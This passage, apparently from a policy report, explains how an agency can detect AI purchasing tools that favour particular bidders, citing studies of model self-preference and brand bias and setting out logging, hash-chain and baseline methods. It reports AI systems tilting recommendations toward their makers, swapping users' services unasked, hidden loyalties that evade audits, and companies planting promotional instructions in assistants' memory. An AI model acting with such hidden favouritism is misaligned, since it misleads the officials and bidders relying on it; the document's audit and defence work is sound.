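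For deliberate tilts, the list of parties to watch for can arguably be short and nearly complete, because anyone who wants to bias a widely used model needs access to it and enough to gain to justify the risk. The leaders of hostile states, senior officials at home and the executives of AI companies come to a few dozen names, and a monitor can test for each. The names matter because questioning a deliberately loyal model rarely exposes it unless the auditor knows whom it favours. Even then, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that detection stayed low.

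The argument suits a chatbot that advises ministers better than it suits a purchasing tool. A regional builder with a friend at the integrator wouldn't be on a list of world leaders, but could still win contracts it didn't deserve. In purchasing, though, only a bidder or someone behind a bidder can gain directly from a recommendation, so the log already contains nearly all the parties to watch, whereas a policy memo may not mention the company that would profit from an option.

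A sensible compromise is to run the full set of tests, including name swaps, on a short list of perhaps ten to twenty parties. The agency fixes this list in advance and records why each party is on it. Everyone else in the log gets only a regular count. If a party's count looks unusually high, the party moves to the short list, and the monitor tests it on new cases, since the old ones raised the suspicion.

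The counts should also separate types of purchase. Khan and colleagues found that models chose the electronics retailer Best Buy in 97% of comparisons when the product was electronic and in 51% when it was groceries. A preference that strong in one category could disappear in an average over all of them. (This one may also be partly deserved, as Best Buy is an electronics shop.)

### Favouring the company that made the model

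Developers are at the top of the list because researchers have repeatedly found models that favour the company that made them. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rank the three companies' products for tasks such as coding, mathematics and scientific reasoning, then compared the rankings with benchmark results. On average the models placed their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than the results justified, equivalent to moving up one place in one ranking out of five. OpenAI's models did this most. Benchmarks are an imperfect record of merit, but comparing the rankings with them makes the 0.2 close to a measure of tilt and not just of popularity.

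The effects are much larger when a model chooses which product to use. *The Quiet Bundling*, a 2026 post on the Free Systems newsletter, describes about 3,600 decisions by two coding agents (programs that write software on request), Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3. In one experiment, the agents had to add an AI feature to 25 pieces of software and could use any company's models. Claude Code chose Anthropic more than 80% of the time, and Codex chose OpenAI almost every time. When the prompt used invented figures to describe the rival's product as faster and better documented, Codex mostly switched, but Claude Code still chose Anthropic in 88% of runs.

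In another experiment, the agents had to appoint an AI model as judge in settings such as contract arbitration and election certification. When given no list of candidates, both agents appointed their own model nearly every time.

A third experiment found no meaningful favouritism. The agents graded 25 pieces of code that the experimenters had randomly labelled as written by Claude, Codex, a human programmer or an unspecified author. Claude graded code labelled as its own about the same as code labelled as Codex's. Codex slightly favoured its own label, but both agents gave their highest grades to code labelled as human. The same agent can therefore grade fairly and still choose its own company's product. An agency whose tool both scores bids and picks a winner needs to test each step.

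The favouritism in Claude Code came largely from the software around the model. When the prompt praised the rival, the model chose Anthropic in 88% of runs inside Claude Code, but in only 16% when the experimenters ran it directly. The model's reasoning in one run suggests that the likely cause was a list of skills that Claude Code supplies. One entry describes when to use Anthropic's tools, and the model treated it as a reason to prefer Anthropic, although the entry doesn't say to do so. Testing the model alone would have missed this, so an agency has to test the finished tool.

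A single line of instructions can have a similar effect. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to match their own name and a rival's to good and bad words. On the companies' public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured their own names in 87% to 98% of the matches. Accessed directly, GPT-4o showed no preference, apparently because nothing told it which model it was. Adding the line "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI" restored the preference. When the line instead identified it as Gemini or Claude, GPT-4o favoured that name almost every time.

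The assigned identity also affected attitudes to companies and people. GPT-4o preferred OpenAI to Google in 98% of matches when told it was ChatGPT and in 10% when told it was Gemini. Its preference for OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, over Google's Sundar Pichai fell from 38% to 9%. These results support listing executives along with their companies and checking the tool's system prompt for an identity line.

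Word-matching tests overstate the tilt to expect in a realistic evaluation. Lehr and colleagues also had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rate job candidates, security software and a medical chatbot on a seven-point scale. Each candidate praised one of the models, and each product ran on one. In 20 of 24 tests, the models gave significantly higher ratings to the option that matched their assigned identity. The gap was at most about 0.25 points when that identity was true and about 0.55 when it was false. A gap of 0.25 points could decide between two nearly tied bids but wouldn't make a poor bid win.

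### Well-known names and close calls

Models also favour companies that had no part in making them. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) examined 591,083 responses from seven models to programming requests in 30 kinds of application. They measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when every provider gets an equal share and approaches 1 when one provider gets everything. The median was 0.80. A high score may only mean that some services are better, so the comparison with market share is more informative. In cloud hosting, Amazon appeared in over 30% of the code, close to its 32% market share, but Microsoft's Azure appeared in only 2% despite a 23% share. Market share is a rough baseline, but a gap that large is hard to explain by merit.

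When users supplied code that already relied on a particular service, the models replaced it with another provider's, without being asked, in 2.0% of responses. Gemini, for instance, swapped a free speech-recognition service for a paid one from Google. In a test with human participants, 87% accepted the code without noticing such a change. The models in this study are from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates are out of date.

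Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, measured how much better an unknown brand's product must be to beat a well-known brand's. They gave three models a list of ten skincare products, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones, with the same price, rating and description. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. But an invented brand won half the time when its rating was only 0.075 stars higher or its price was 7.3% lower. When the real brand was clearly worse, the models chose it in fewer than 5% of trials. Across all conditions, product quality explained 82.4% of the variation in ranking, position in the list 6.5% and brand 1.2%.

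Brand matters a great deal in a near-tie, and a purchasing office has 150 of those a month, so an auditor who saw only the 1.2% might underestimate its effect. The complete dominance is probably an upper limit, because the rivals were names no model had encountered, whereas V's competitors are mostly established firms. The result also varied by model. At the smallest rating advantage tested, the invented brand beat the real one in 92% of trials with GPT-4o-mini and 22% with Claude Sonnet.

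Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, had 12 models, several of them released this year, search the web for products, hotels and academic papers. They compared items that met the same requirements but came from different websites, and rotated the order so that each item appeared in every position. For the four most common websites in each field, they found a significant preference in 110 of 144 combinations of model and website. Compared with items from an average site, models typically selected items from a site they favoured 15 percentage points more often, and items from a site they avoided 18 points less often.

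When an item from a favoured site met one fewer requirement than an item from an avoided site, and the model selected only one of the two, it chose the worse item 68% of the time. When the worse item came from the avoided site instead, the model chose it 2% of the time. When both sites were neutral, it chose the worse item 19% of the time.

The difference from Chu and Hou's result probably comes from the information available. Their products had a few figures that a model could compare directly, while search results are patchy and leave more to guesswork. When Song and colleagues supplied the missing information, models relied less on the source. Hiding the source also weakened the preference, and relabelling the same item with a favoured site's name raised its chances of being chosen in every model and field. Public bids are usually more complete than search results, which should reduce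 the effect, but a bidder's name could have more influence when two bids have different gaps.

Changing the model may not remove a preference. For 10 of the 12 websites, no model favoured the site while another avoided it, and the newer models in two families had stronger preferences than the older ones. Asking for fairness does not reliably help either. Zhang and colleagues found no significant improvement when they asked for a fair and objective answer, and Khan and colleagues had little success telling models to ignore the source. Song and colleagues did reduce the preference with a prompt aimed at the model's assumptions about particular sources, so the wording seems to matter.

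The way a bid is written can affect a model's choice, regardless of who the bidder is. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,245 profiles in which models favoured job applications written by their own model family. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed other data and found no detectable preference of that kind. All five models it covered chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while a person chose them 36% of the time. Its author sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, though the data are public. If V writes its bids with a language model and its rivals don't, V's share may rise because of the writing, without any preference for V's name. A name swap would not detect this effect.

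### Favouring a country

Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, built a test called ChoiceEval to measure national favouritism. In March 2025 they tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 with 2,070 consumer questions on ten topics, from laptops to universities. They recorded the top five recommendations and compared how often American, European and Asian names came up.

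GPT-4o recommended American electric cars about three times as often as European ones. It recommended American universities almost nine times as often, although a leading world ranking had five European and four American universities in its top ten. It recommended American laptops over 100 times as often, but few large laptop makers are European, which may explain most of that gap. The study's comparisons with sales figures and rankings are rough, and asking questions in English may lead to more recommendations of American options.

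The model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, also leaned toward American names on most topics, though less strongly than the two American models did. But it recommended American running shoes over Asian ones by a slightly wider margin than they did. Testing it only for favouritism toward China would have missed its lean toward American names and products. Both the developer's country and the country that dominates the training text belong on the list of parties to watch for.

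### Accident and intent

Nobody has shown that any of these preferences was deliberate, and they can arise in ordinary training. Song and colleagues trained models on examples where the better item more often came from one source, and the models learned to prefer that source. Claude Code's preference comes closer to being deliberate, since Anthropic benefits from it and wrote the list of skills, but the entry in that list reads as a rule about when to use a tool.

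There is no public evidence of a deliberate tilt toward a party in a deployed government tool. This is weak reassurance, because no rule requires agencies to look for one, and an agency that found one might not publish it. Studies of accidental favouritism are a poor guide to the size of a deliberate tilt, because whoever plants one can choose its size and, if careful, would keep it small. An agency therefore has to base its detection target for deliberate tilts on how much harm it is willing to miss.

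### How far the results carry over to official decisions

None of these studies had a model rank real bids in a public tender. An official process has features that should reduce favouritism, such as published criteria, fuller files and sometimes hidden names. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), an experiment on supply-chain bargaining, deliberately left out the approval rules, cost databases and human sign-off used in commercial purchasing. The consumer studies also lacked these, though human sign-off does little to prevent favouritism when the options are nearly tied.

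Evidence from tasks closer to government work is mixed. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) tested language models on immigration decisions and found no strong preference for applicants from particular countries, though it used older models such as GPT-3.5. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) cites research in which reviews written with a language model's help favoured elite institutions and prominent authors. Tools used in grant programmes could therefore favour famous universities, the equivalent of incumbent suppliers.

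Names have the most influence when the options are close or there is little information about them. That should hold for bids as much as for moisturisers, but the published figures probably carry over less well, because the size of the effect depends on the tool's instructions, the quality of the files and who the rivals are. An agency should use those figures as a starting point and replace them once it has name-swap results from its own tool.

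### The smallest tilt to plan for

Of the comparisons in these studies, Song and colleagues' matched items are the closest to near-ties, because the competing items meet the same requirements. The typical preference for a favoured source in those comparisons was 15 points. If V had that advantage, its share of the invented office's near-ties would rise from 20% to 35%, or from 30 to about 52 of the 150. A purchasing office has better files than a web search, so it seems reasonable to reduce the figure by a third, to 10 points, though this is a judgement and no study has measured the reduction. V's tilt in the invented example is also 10 points.

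| V's near-ties a month (fair number: 30) | V's share of all purchases | Extra contracts a year |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 21% | $4.8 million |
| 45 | 23% | $14.4 million |
| 52 or 53 | 24.5% | $21.6 million |
| All 150 | 44% | $115.2 million |

An office can therefore reasonably plan to detect tilts as small as 10 points in the near-ties, or 3 points overall. The last row corresponds to the complete dominance in Chu and Hou's experiment, which an office would hardly need a statistical test to notice. The tilt in the first row still involves a lot of money, but a tilt one-third the size takes roughly nine times as many cases to detect, and a single office might wait well over a year for them. An audit office that pools the logs of several agencies could reasonably aim to detect the smaller tilt.

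The 3-point figure assumes that near-ties make up 30% of purchases. If they made up 10%, the same preference would move V's overall share by only 1 point, so the target is better stated as a change in the share of near-ties won. It also needs adjusting for parties with a small baseline share. A 10-point rise is plausible for a supplier that should win 20% of its near-ties, but it would more than triple the share of one that should win 4%. The tilt raised the number of near-ties V won by half, and the same proportional rise is a more sensible target for small suppliers.

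Purchases of AI and cloud services need separate treatment. When the developer's own products are among the options, the tilt could reach tens of points, as it did in Claude Code. An agency may make only a few such purchases a year, but a few dozen replays can reveal an effect that large. For a tool that picks cases for inspection or drafts options for a minister, the agency should base the target on the harm a wrong choice does, since contract values don't help. In each case it should record the figure before anyone sees the results, so that nobody can choose a threshold the tool happens to pass.

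The monitor should also look for parties the tool avoids. Song and colleagues found that models avoided some sources at least as strongly as they favoured others. Suppose the tool avoids one of V's four rivals, and that rival's share of near-ties falls from 20% to 2%. If the other four bidders split those 18 points evenly, V gains 4.5 points, nearly half of the 10-point target, even though the tool doesn't favour V. V's three remaining rivals would gain the same amount, which would point to avoidance as the cause.

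## What to log

To find a 10-point tilt among the near-ties, a monitor has to know which purchases were near-ties, who bid in each and how the tool ranked the bidders. The office has to record this while the tool is running, because a few months later the supplier may have replaced the model and the web pages the tool used may have changed.

### Why a list of winners can't reveal a tilt

Any purchasing office can list the contracts it awarded, but that list can't show whether the tool favours a supplier unless it also records how many bidders were eligible for each purchase. In the invented example, if officials follow the tool, 115 of the 500 purchases each month go to Supplier V. If every purchase had five equally good bidders, V's fair number would be 100. But if 300 of the purchases had only four eligible bidders, V's fair number would be a quarter of 300 plus a fifth of 200, which is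 115.

The log also needs to include every bid excluded before the ranking and the reason for its exclusion. Suppose five suppliers qualified every time, but the tool wrongly screened out one of V's rivals in 300 purchases. V would again win about 115, and the ranking of the remaining bids would look fair. A monitor could find the fault only from the records of excluded bids and the reasons given.

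A list of winners also doesn't show which purchases were near-ties, where the tilt towards favoured parties operates, and which had a clear winner. The office needs the scores to tell them apart.

When a tool picks which restaurants to inspect, a favoured party gains by not being picked. A log of only the selected restaurants would not show a chain that the tool kept passing over. The agency therefore has to log every restaurant the tool could have chosen.

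### A complete entry

In this entry from the invented office, V bid through a subsidiary, V Seating, and a sixth company, T, bid without the required insurance.

| Field | Entry | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Purchase 212, September 2026, office furniture | In which kinds of purchase does V do well? |
| Case inputs | 200 chairs within 30 days; published criteria; full text of six bids | Would a person deciding afresh choose V? |
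| Excluded bids | T, no proof of insurance | Does the tool screen out V's rivals too readily? |
| Candidates, in the order the tool read them | X, V Seating, Z, W, Y | How often could V have won? |
| Scores and ranking | V Seating 86, W 85, X 79, Y 74, Z 71 | Was this a near-tie? |
| Recommendation and reasons | V Seating: same price as W, delivers two days sooner | Do the same reasons count when they favour a rival? |
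| Model and settings | Model 4.1.3, tool 2.8, randomness 0.2, seed 4471 | Did V's share change after an update? |
| Instructions | Full text of system prompt 18 and of the official's request | Did new wording help V? |
| Retrieved documents | Delivery records for all five; two web searches and their results | Did the tool read kinder material about V? |
| Stored memory | Two notes on delivery addresses, saved in June | Has someone planted a preference? |
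| Official's decision | Accepted V Seating, "earlier delivery"; opened two bids | How often do officials correct the tool? |
| Times (UTC) | 14 September: tool ran 10:31:07, official opened the case 14:02:40, signed 14:06:15 | When did a tilt begin? |
| Party | V Seating is party 17, owned by V since March 2021; owners of the other bidders | Do several names belong to one winner? |

The tool's reasons leave out the longer warranty W offered on the chairs. A monitor who has the full bids as well as the reasons can check whether the tool gives warranties more weight when doing so benefits V.

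The tool's stated reasons may not be what produced its ranking, so the log should also include the searches it ran and any reasoning text the supplier makes available. Users found from such records that Grok 4 was consulting Elon Musk's opinions. The log should include the order of the bids, because order made a difference in Chu and Hou's experiment. If the purchasing software always puts V's bid first, V could gain from its position rather than its name.

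The office should log every run of the tool, including those the official discards. An official who favours one party could reword her request until the tool gives the answer she wants. If the software saved only the last run, her preference would look like bias in the tool.

She should also give a reason when she accepts a recommendation, not only when she overrides one. Four minutes may be enough for a simple purchase, but if officials sign off on most near-ties within seconds, their agreement is poor evidence that V deserved to win.

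The model field needs an exact version number. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) recommends that a government system be able to reproduce a decision when someone challenges it, giving the same outputs for the same inputs. The recommendation concerns decisions about individuals, but it also suits a losing bidder who challenges a decision. Reproducing a language model's output is hard because the words are usually chosen partly at random. Logging the randomness setting and the seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random choices, helps to repeat a run, though a model on a supplier's servers may still give a slightly different answer.

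### What the tool read and remembered

Companies are already trying to influence what AI assistants remember about them. Microsoft (2026) reviewed 60 days of email traffic and found 50 distinct attempts to plant promotional instructions in assistants' memory. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. The companies typically tried to make the assistant remember them as a trusted source, and the most aggressive attempts inserted whole passages of marketing copy. All 31 were real businesses, including one that sold security products, rather than criminal hackers.

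These were attempts, and Microsoft didn't measure how many recommendations they changed. The effect varied between assistants and over time. Microsoft sells an AI assistant and security software, so it has an interest in the subject, and it says its own protections have stopped some of the previously reported behaviour. It describes no case in a government tool, but it gives a similar invented example, in which a finance chief signs a large cloud contract on the advice of an assistant whose memory had acquired a preference for the supplier weeks earlier.

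In the purchasing office, a note planted in the tool's memory could favour V in hundreds of later cases while the model and the system prompt stayed the same. A monitor with only the bids and rankings would see V's share rise in August with no apparent cause. If every log entry includes the memory as it stood at the time, the monitor can find the first entry containing the note and look for the document or session that put it there. Microsoft advises users to delete suspicious memories, but an official should do so only after someone has saved a copy, because the memory is the best evidence of where the bias came from.

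The office should also save the text of retrieved documents exactly as the tool received it, including anything a person viewing the page wouldn't see. A link isn't enough, since the page's owner can change the page the next day. The office can store each document once and refer to it from every log entry that used it. Even at 50 megabytes a purchase, the invented office would need about 300 gigabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary disk.

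### The ISO/IEC logging standard

Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, are close to completing a standard for AI logs, numbered 24970. National members voted on a draft, *Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC, 2025), until February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the standard had just reached the final-draft stage on 5 June. The list of standards that ISO (2026) published in July does not include the standard. A European companion, *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (BSI, 2026), was also a draft when the British standards body issued it in May.

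The 2025 draft would give the purchasing office a sound basic structure for logs. Each entry can include a time, a source, a type of event and the data, and overrides count as a type of event. Where feasible, entries should follow the order of the events. The supplier's documentation must cover how long to keep the data and what the system does if the log runs out of space.

But an office could follow the draft and still be unable to detect a tilt, because under the draft organisations choose which events to log according to risk. A routine recommendation of V is not an error or an attack, so a supplier might reasonably decide to log very little about it. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, doesn't include losing candidates among the required contents of log entries, which are details of errors, how the system handled them, times, and identifiers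 for components and users.

The office can close this gap by listing favouritism toward a party in its own risk assessment and writing the fields in the table above into the contract. ISO/IEC concede in the draft's introduction that developers can't fully know what is worth logging until a system is running. That is a good reason to log extra fields at first and drop the useless ones later, since the office can't recover data it never kept.

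### Making the log hard to alter

*Outsourced & Automated* (Fergusson, 2023) describes how, in 2021, a subcontractor's employee got into the unemployment claims system that the consulting firm Deloitte ran for Ohio and removed fraud flags in exchange for payment. She could still do this after her employer had fired her. Someone with similar access to the purchasing log could hide the tilt by replacing V's name in a few dozen entries.

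The first protection is append-only storage, which allows new entries but prevents anyone from editing or deleting old ones. To correct a mistake, an official adds a new entry that refers to the old one. An administrator may still be able to switch this protection off, so the log also needs a way to detect changes.

A chain of hashes can reveal changes to the log. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data, and any change to the data almost certainly gives a different code. In a chain, the computer calculates each entry's hash from that entry and the previous hash.

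A toy version with three purchases shows how the hash chain works. Suppliers V, W and X are numbered 1, 2 and 3, and each entry is the purchase number followed by the recommended supplier's number. Each hash is the last three digits of (7 × previous hash) + entry, and the chain starts from 0.

| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase 211, X recommended: 2113 | 0 × 7 + 2113 = 2113 | 113 |
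| Purchase 212, V recommended: 2121 | 113 × 7 + 2121 = 2912 | 912 |
| Purchase 213, W recommended: 2132 | 912 × 7 + 2132 = 8516 | 516 |

Now suppose someone changes purchase 212 to show that the tool recommended W.

1. The entry becomes 2122, and its hash should be 913. The stored hash is 912, so the change is visible.
2. The culprit replaces 912 with 913. Now purchase 213 doesn't fit, because its hash should be 523 and the log has 516.
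3. The culprit replaces that one as well, and the log is consistent again.
4. The inspector general, who received the hash 516 on the day of the purchase, compares it with 523 and knows that someone has rewritten the log.

Deleting purchase 212 would also change the last hash, to 923. This toy version has only a thousand possible hashes, so a forger could easily find two entries with the same one. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose hashes are 64 characters long, and nobody knows a practical way to find a match.

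The fourth step works only if neither the office nor the tool's supplier can alter or delete the outside copy. The last hash alone would prove that someone had changed the log, but the inspector general needs the full entries to see what they changed. VeritasChain Standards Organization, which promotes its own framework for such records, also recommends digitally signing each entry to show who issued it and depositing hashes in an outside log that nobody can rewrite. Its evidence is a press release, but the methods are well established.

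A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the system wrote it, or that the system wrote an entry for every purchase. If the supplier's software records a false model version from the start, the false version gets a valid hash.

### When the supplier hosts the tool

The agency should keep its own record of everything that passes between its officials and the tool. It can route the traffic through a server it controls and save each request and answer there. This captures the bids, the rankings and the reasons without relying on the supplier.

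The supplier holds the system prompt, the retrieved documents, the memory and the model version. Fergusson, who studied state and local contracts, writes that AI vendors routinely use trade secret law and contract terms to keep information about their systems private. An agency therefore has to settle its access to these fields before it signs a contract. The contract should require the supplier to return them with every answer. It should also require the supplier to hand over the whole log in a usable format when the contract ends, because the agency could otherwise lose the evidence when it changes supplier.

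If a supplier objects that its system prompt is a trade secret, it could send the agency only a hash of the prompt with each answer and deposit the full text with the inspector general. The agency would see when the prompt changed, and the inspector general could read the change. This arrangement is second best because it still relies on the supplier to report the prompt it used.

### How long to keep entries, and who may see them

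The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short to reveal slow drift, and investigations take time. Three years of full entries is a more sensible minimum, though no study has tested that figure. After that, the office can delete the bids and documents but keep a shorter record of parties, scores, versions and decisions for as long as it uses the tool. If anyone suspects that the tool favours certain parties, all deletion should stop.

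According to VDE, the draft standard reserves long-term storage for logs that serve a regulatory or legal purpose. The office should therefore record that it keeps the log to check for favouritism, and state how long it will keep it.

Bids contain personal details, such as the names of employees and referees, and grant applications contain far more. The monitor rarely needs these people's names, so the copy used for counting can replace them with codes. Software that removes identities automatically needs checking, because ISO/IEC define de-identification to cover organisations as well as individuals. If the software also removed company names, the monitor couldn't count outcomes by company. Where the parties are individuals, as with some grants, each person needs a code that stays the same from case to case, and someone other than the monitor should hold the list that links codes to names.

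Deleting personal data from a chained log would break the chain. To avoid this, the office can encrypt the personal data in each entry, using a separate key for each entry, and calculate the hash from the encrypted text. Destroying the key later makes the data unreadable and leaves the hashes valid. VeritasChain Standards Organization presents this method as compatible with European privacy law, but the organization is promoting a product, so the agency should ask its data protection authority before using it.

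The log also affects officials, because it shows how long each of them spent on every case and how often they disagreed with the tool. If managers used it to judge staff, officials might stop overriding the tool, so the agency should use the log only to check the tool and investigate misconduct.

Secrecy matters most before the award, when V could learn from a leaked entry exactly what price it has to beat. Only the hash should leave the office until the contract is signed, after which the full entry can follow. The system should add a long random number to each entry before calculating the hash. Otherwise, someone who knew most of an entry could try likely prices until the hash matched.

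Bids remain sensitive after the contract is awarded, because the same companies will compete again next month. Outside monitors should be bound by confidentiality and delete their copies of the log when they finish. The tool's supplier needs similar limits, particularly if it or a business partner also bids, since the log on its servers contains every rival's prices.

### How to recognise a bad log

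The simplest way to check that the log is complete is to compare it with a system that the tool's supplier doesn't run. Suppose the payment system shows 500 purchases in September and the log has 488. If the 12 missing purchases were typical, V would have won about three of them. If V won all 12, its actual share would be 23%, but the log would show 103 of 488, or 21.1%, and a tilt of 3 points would look like one of about 1 point. A small gap in the log can hide most of a small tilt, so the monitor should first look up who won the missing purchases.

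Any decision with no matching recommendation needs an explanation. The official may have decided without the tool, which is allowed, or may have pasted the bids into a general chatbot that keeps no record the office can access. Recommendations that match no decision may come from runs the official discarded, and if these cluster around one supplier, it is worth asking why.

A model field set to "latest" is another bad sign, because it won't change when the model is updated. A prompt number that stays the same even though the style of the tool's answers has changed is also a bad sign. Reasons that cite a delivery report that isn't listed among the retrieved documents suggest that the log omits part of what the tool read. If hundreds of entries have the same timestamp, someone may have written them afterwards in one batch.

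Many gaps in the log have innocent causes, such as a power cut or a move to new servers. The office should add an entry for each known outage, with its start, end and cause, so that unexplained gaps stand out. It can also set the tool to stop whenever logging stops. Officials would have to rank bids themselves during an outage, but nobody could get an unrecorded recommendation by switching off the log.

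## Estimating the share each party should have received

Supplier V's 115 recommendations in a month suggest a tilt only if V should have received about 100. The log doesn't show how many V should have received, so the monitor has to estimate it. One estimate is V's share in an earlier period. Another is the share V's bids should earn, given their price and quality and the kinds of purchase the office made. The monitor can also measure how V's share moved after a change with a known date, such as a model update, and compare that with how it moved at an office the change didn't reach. Each estimate rests on an assumption that can fail, and a wrong estimate can hide favouritism or suggest it where there is none.

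### The party's share in an earlier period

If V received 20% of the recommendations last year, the office can expect V to receive 20% this month. This baseline needs only counts, so a monitor can calculate it for every party in the log. It assumes that nothing affecting V's deserved share has changed, including the rivals, their prices and the kinds of goods the office buys. That may be true from one month to the next but rarely over two years.

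This baseline also misses a tilt that was there from the start, since V's share would then have been 23% in every month. A baseline from the earlier years, when officials ranked the bids themselves, would help only if those officials were fair. *Agency Independence, Campaign Contributions, and Favoritism in US Federal Government Contracting* (Fazekas, Ferrali and Wachs, 2022) linked nearly half a million large federal contracts from 2004 to 2015 to political donations by the suppliers' employees. It scored each contract on a favouritism risk index built from seven warning signs, such as a single bidder or the lack of a public notice. It then compared each contract with others that the same agency had awarded in the same state, for the same type of product, during the same two-year term of Congress.

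Contracts held by bigger donors scored higher on the index. An increase in donations from $10,000 to $5 million was associated with a rise of about a quarter of a standard deviation, with most of the effect coming from donations to the president's party. In the agencies least insulated from politics, the same increase added a further third of a standard deviation. *Agency Design, Favoritism and Procurement in the United States* (Dahlström, Fazekas and Lewis) makes the related argument that more politicised agencies favour firms connected to political parties.

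The index measures risk, and a single bid may mean only that one company makes the part. *Computational Approaches to the Study of Corruption* (2022), a survey of the field, accepts that no number of red flags can prove a particular contract corrupt, but argues that they are useful in aggregate. The average effect is reason enough for a monitor to distrust old awards as a standard of fairness. If officials gave V 23% for years because the head of the office liked its sales team, a tilted tool that also gave V 23% would match their record. A tool trained on those awards might well have learned its tilt from them. Conversely, if officials had unfairly held V to 17%, a fair tool that gave it 20% would look biased.

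### Adjusting for the mix of cases

Suppose V is stronger in furniture than in other goods. In March the office makes 200 furniture purchases. In June a new building opens, and the office makes 275.

| Type of purchase | March purchases | V recommended | June purchases | V recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 200 | 64 (32%) | 275 | 88 (32%) |
| Everything else | 300 | 36 (12%) | 225 | 27 (12%) |
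| All | 500 | 100 (20%) | 500 | 115 (23%) |

V's overall share rises by 3 points, as much as it does with the tilt in the original example, but its share within each type of purchase hasn't changed. The monitor calculates the June baseline by applying the March rates to the June purchases, which gives 115 (32% of 275 plus 12% of 225). V received 115, so there is no excess.

The adjustment depends on sensible categories. If the office lumped desks together with printer paper, the rise would reappear. If it split purchases into fifty types, most types would contain too few cases to give a reliable rate. The method also assumes that the March rates were fair, so it can't detect a tilt that was already present in March.

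The opposite error is to assume that a steady share means nothing is wrong. Suppose V raises its prices in the spring and is now clearly the best bidder in 55 purchases a month, down from 70. Over the same months, the tool begins to favour V in near-ties, which can keep its share steady when it should have fallen.

| Purchases in a month | V before the price rise | V after, no tilt | V after, with tilt |
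|---|---|---|---|
| 350 with a clear winner | 70 | 55 | 55 |
| 150 near-ties | 30 | 30 | 45 |
| All 500 | 100 (20%) | 85 (17%) | 100 (20%) |

V's share is 20% both before and after, so a chart of it would show no change. But V's baseline has fallen to 17%, which means V is getting 15 contracts a month that it shouldn't. Even 17% is too high, because V is now more expensive and should reach fewer near-ties than before. The monitor can detect this only if the baseline responds to the quality of the bids.

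### Adjusting for the merits of the bids

A conditional choice model estimates how likely each bid is to win, given the other bids in the same purchase. The monitor first gives each bid a merit value, *m*, by adding up its advantages, each multiplied by a weight. A day's faster delivery might add 0.1, for example, and a 1% higher price might subtract 0.2. The model then turns the five merit values into probabilities:

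P(V) = exp(*m*V) / [exp(*m*V) + exp(*m*W) + exp(*m*X) + exp(*m*Y) + exp(*m*Z)]

Here exp is the exponential function, which makes every value positive and gives better bids a larger share of the total. If all five merit values are equal, each supplier has a 20% chance of being recommended. If V delivers two days sooner and the bids are otherwise equal, its merit value is 0.2 higher and its chance rises to 23.4%. The sum of V's chances over all 500 purchases is the number of recommendations V should expect that month.

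The monitor can also add a bonus for V's name to the model and estimate its size from the data. In near-ties between five equal bids, V's share of 30% corresponds to a bonus of 0.54. With the weights above, V's name raises its score as much as delivering five days sooner would. This is easier to explain to an official than a percentage, and she can ask whether anything about V justifies it.

If the office publishes a formula for the weights, such as 60% for price and 40% for quality, the monitor should use it. Otherwise a statistics program can find the weights that best fit the tool's past choices, but a tilt can distort them. Suppose V usually offers the longest warranty and wins more often than it should. The fitted weight for warranties may then be too high, which would make the tilt look like merit. To avoid this, the monitor can delete V from every logged ranking, fit the weights to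 the order of the other four parties, and then apply those weights to V. This works as long as the tool treats those four evenly.

The tool's own scores don't belong in the model. In purchase 212, the tool gave V Seating 86 and W 85. If two of V's points were for its name, a model that took the scores as a measure of quality would predict V's win, and the favouritism would go undetected. Price, delivery time and warranty length come from the bids, so the tool can't inflate them. For qualities that need judgement, such as how comfortable a chair is, the monitor needs scores from people who haven't seen the tool's.

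The main assumption is that the model includes every merit that matters. If the office knows that V has been delivering late but the log doesn't record it, V's baseline will be too high and may hide a tilt. An unrecorded strength, such as a helpful repair service, would make a fair tool look tilted. The model also assumes that an extra bidder takes business from all the others in proportion to their shares. This assumption fails when two bids are nearly identical, as when V's owner offers the same chair through two subsidiaries.

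### A disparity that no single file showed

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) shows how much each adjustment can matter. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't record taxpayers' race, and software selects many of the returns it audits. The researchers examined about 148 million returns for the 2014 tax year and 780,000 audits. They used names and neighbourhoods to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black, and checked their method against North Carolina voter records, which list race.

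Researchers found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Because audits are rare, the difference was only about one taxpayer in a hundred, and nobody could have seen it in a single taxpayer's file. The researchers had to work out what rate each group should have faced, much as a monitor has to do for V.

Differences in the mix of cases can explain part of the gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers. People who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low and middle earners in work, are audited at over four times the rate of other taxpayers, and Black taxpayers claim it more often. In the main calculation, this explained only about a fifth of the gap, though other ways of dividing up the gap give different figures. Most of the gap was between Black and other claimants of the credit.

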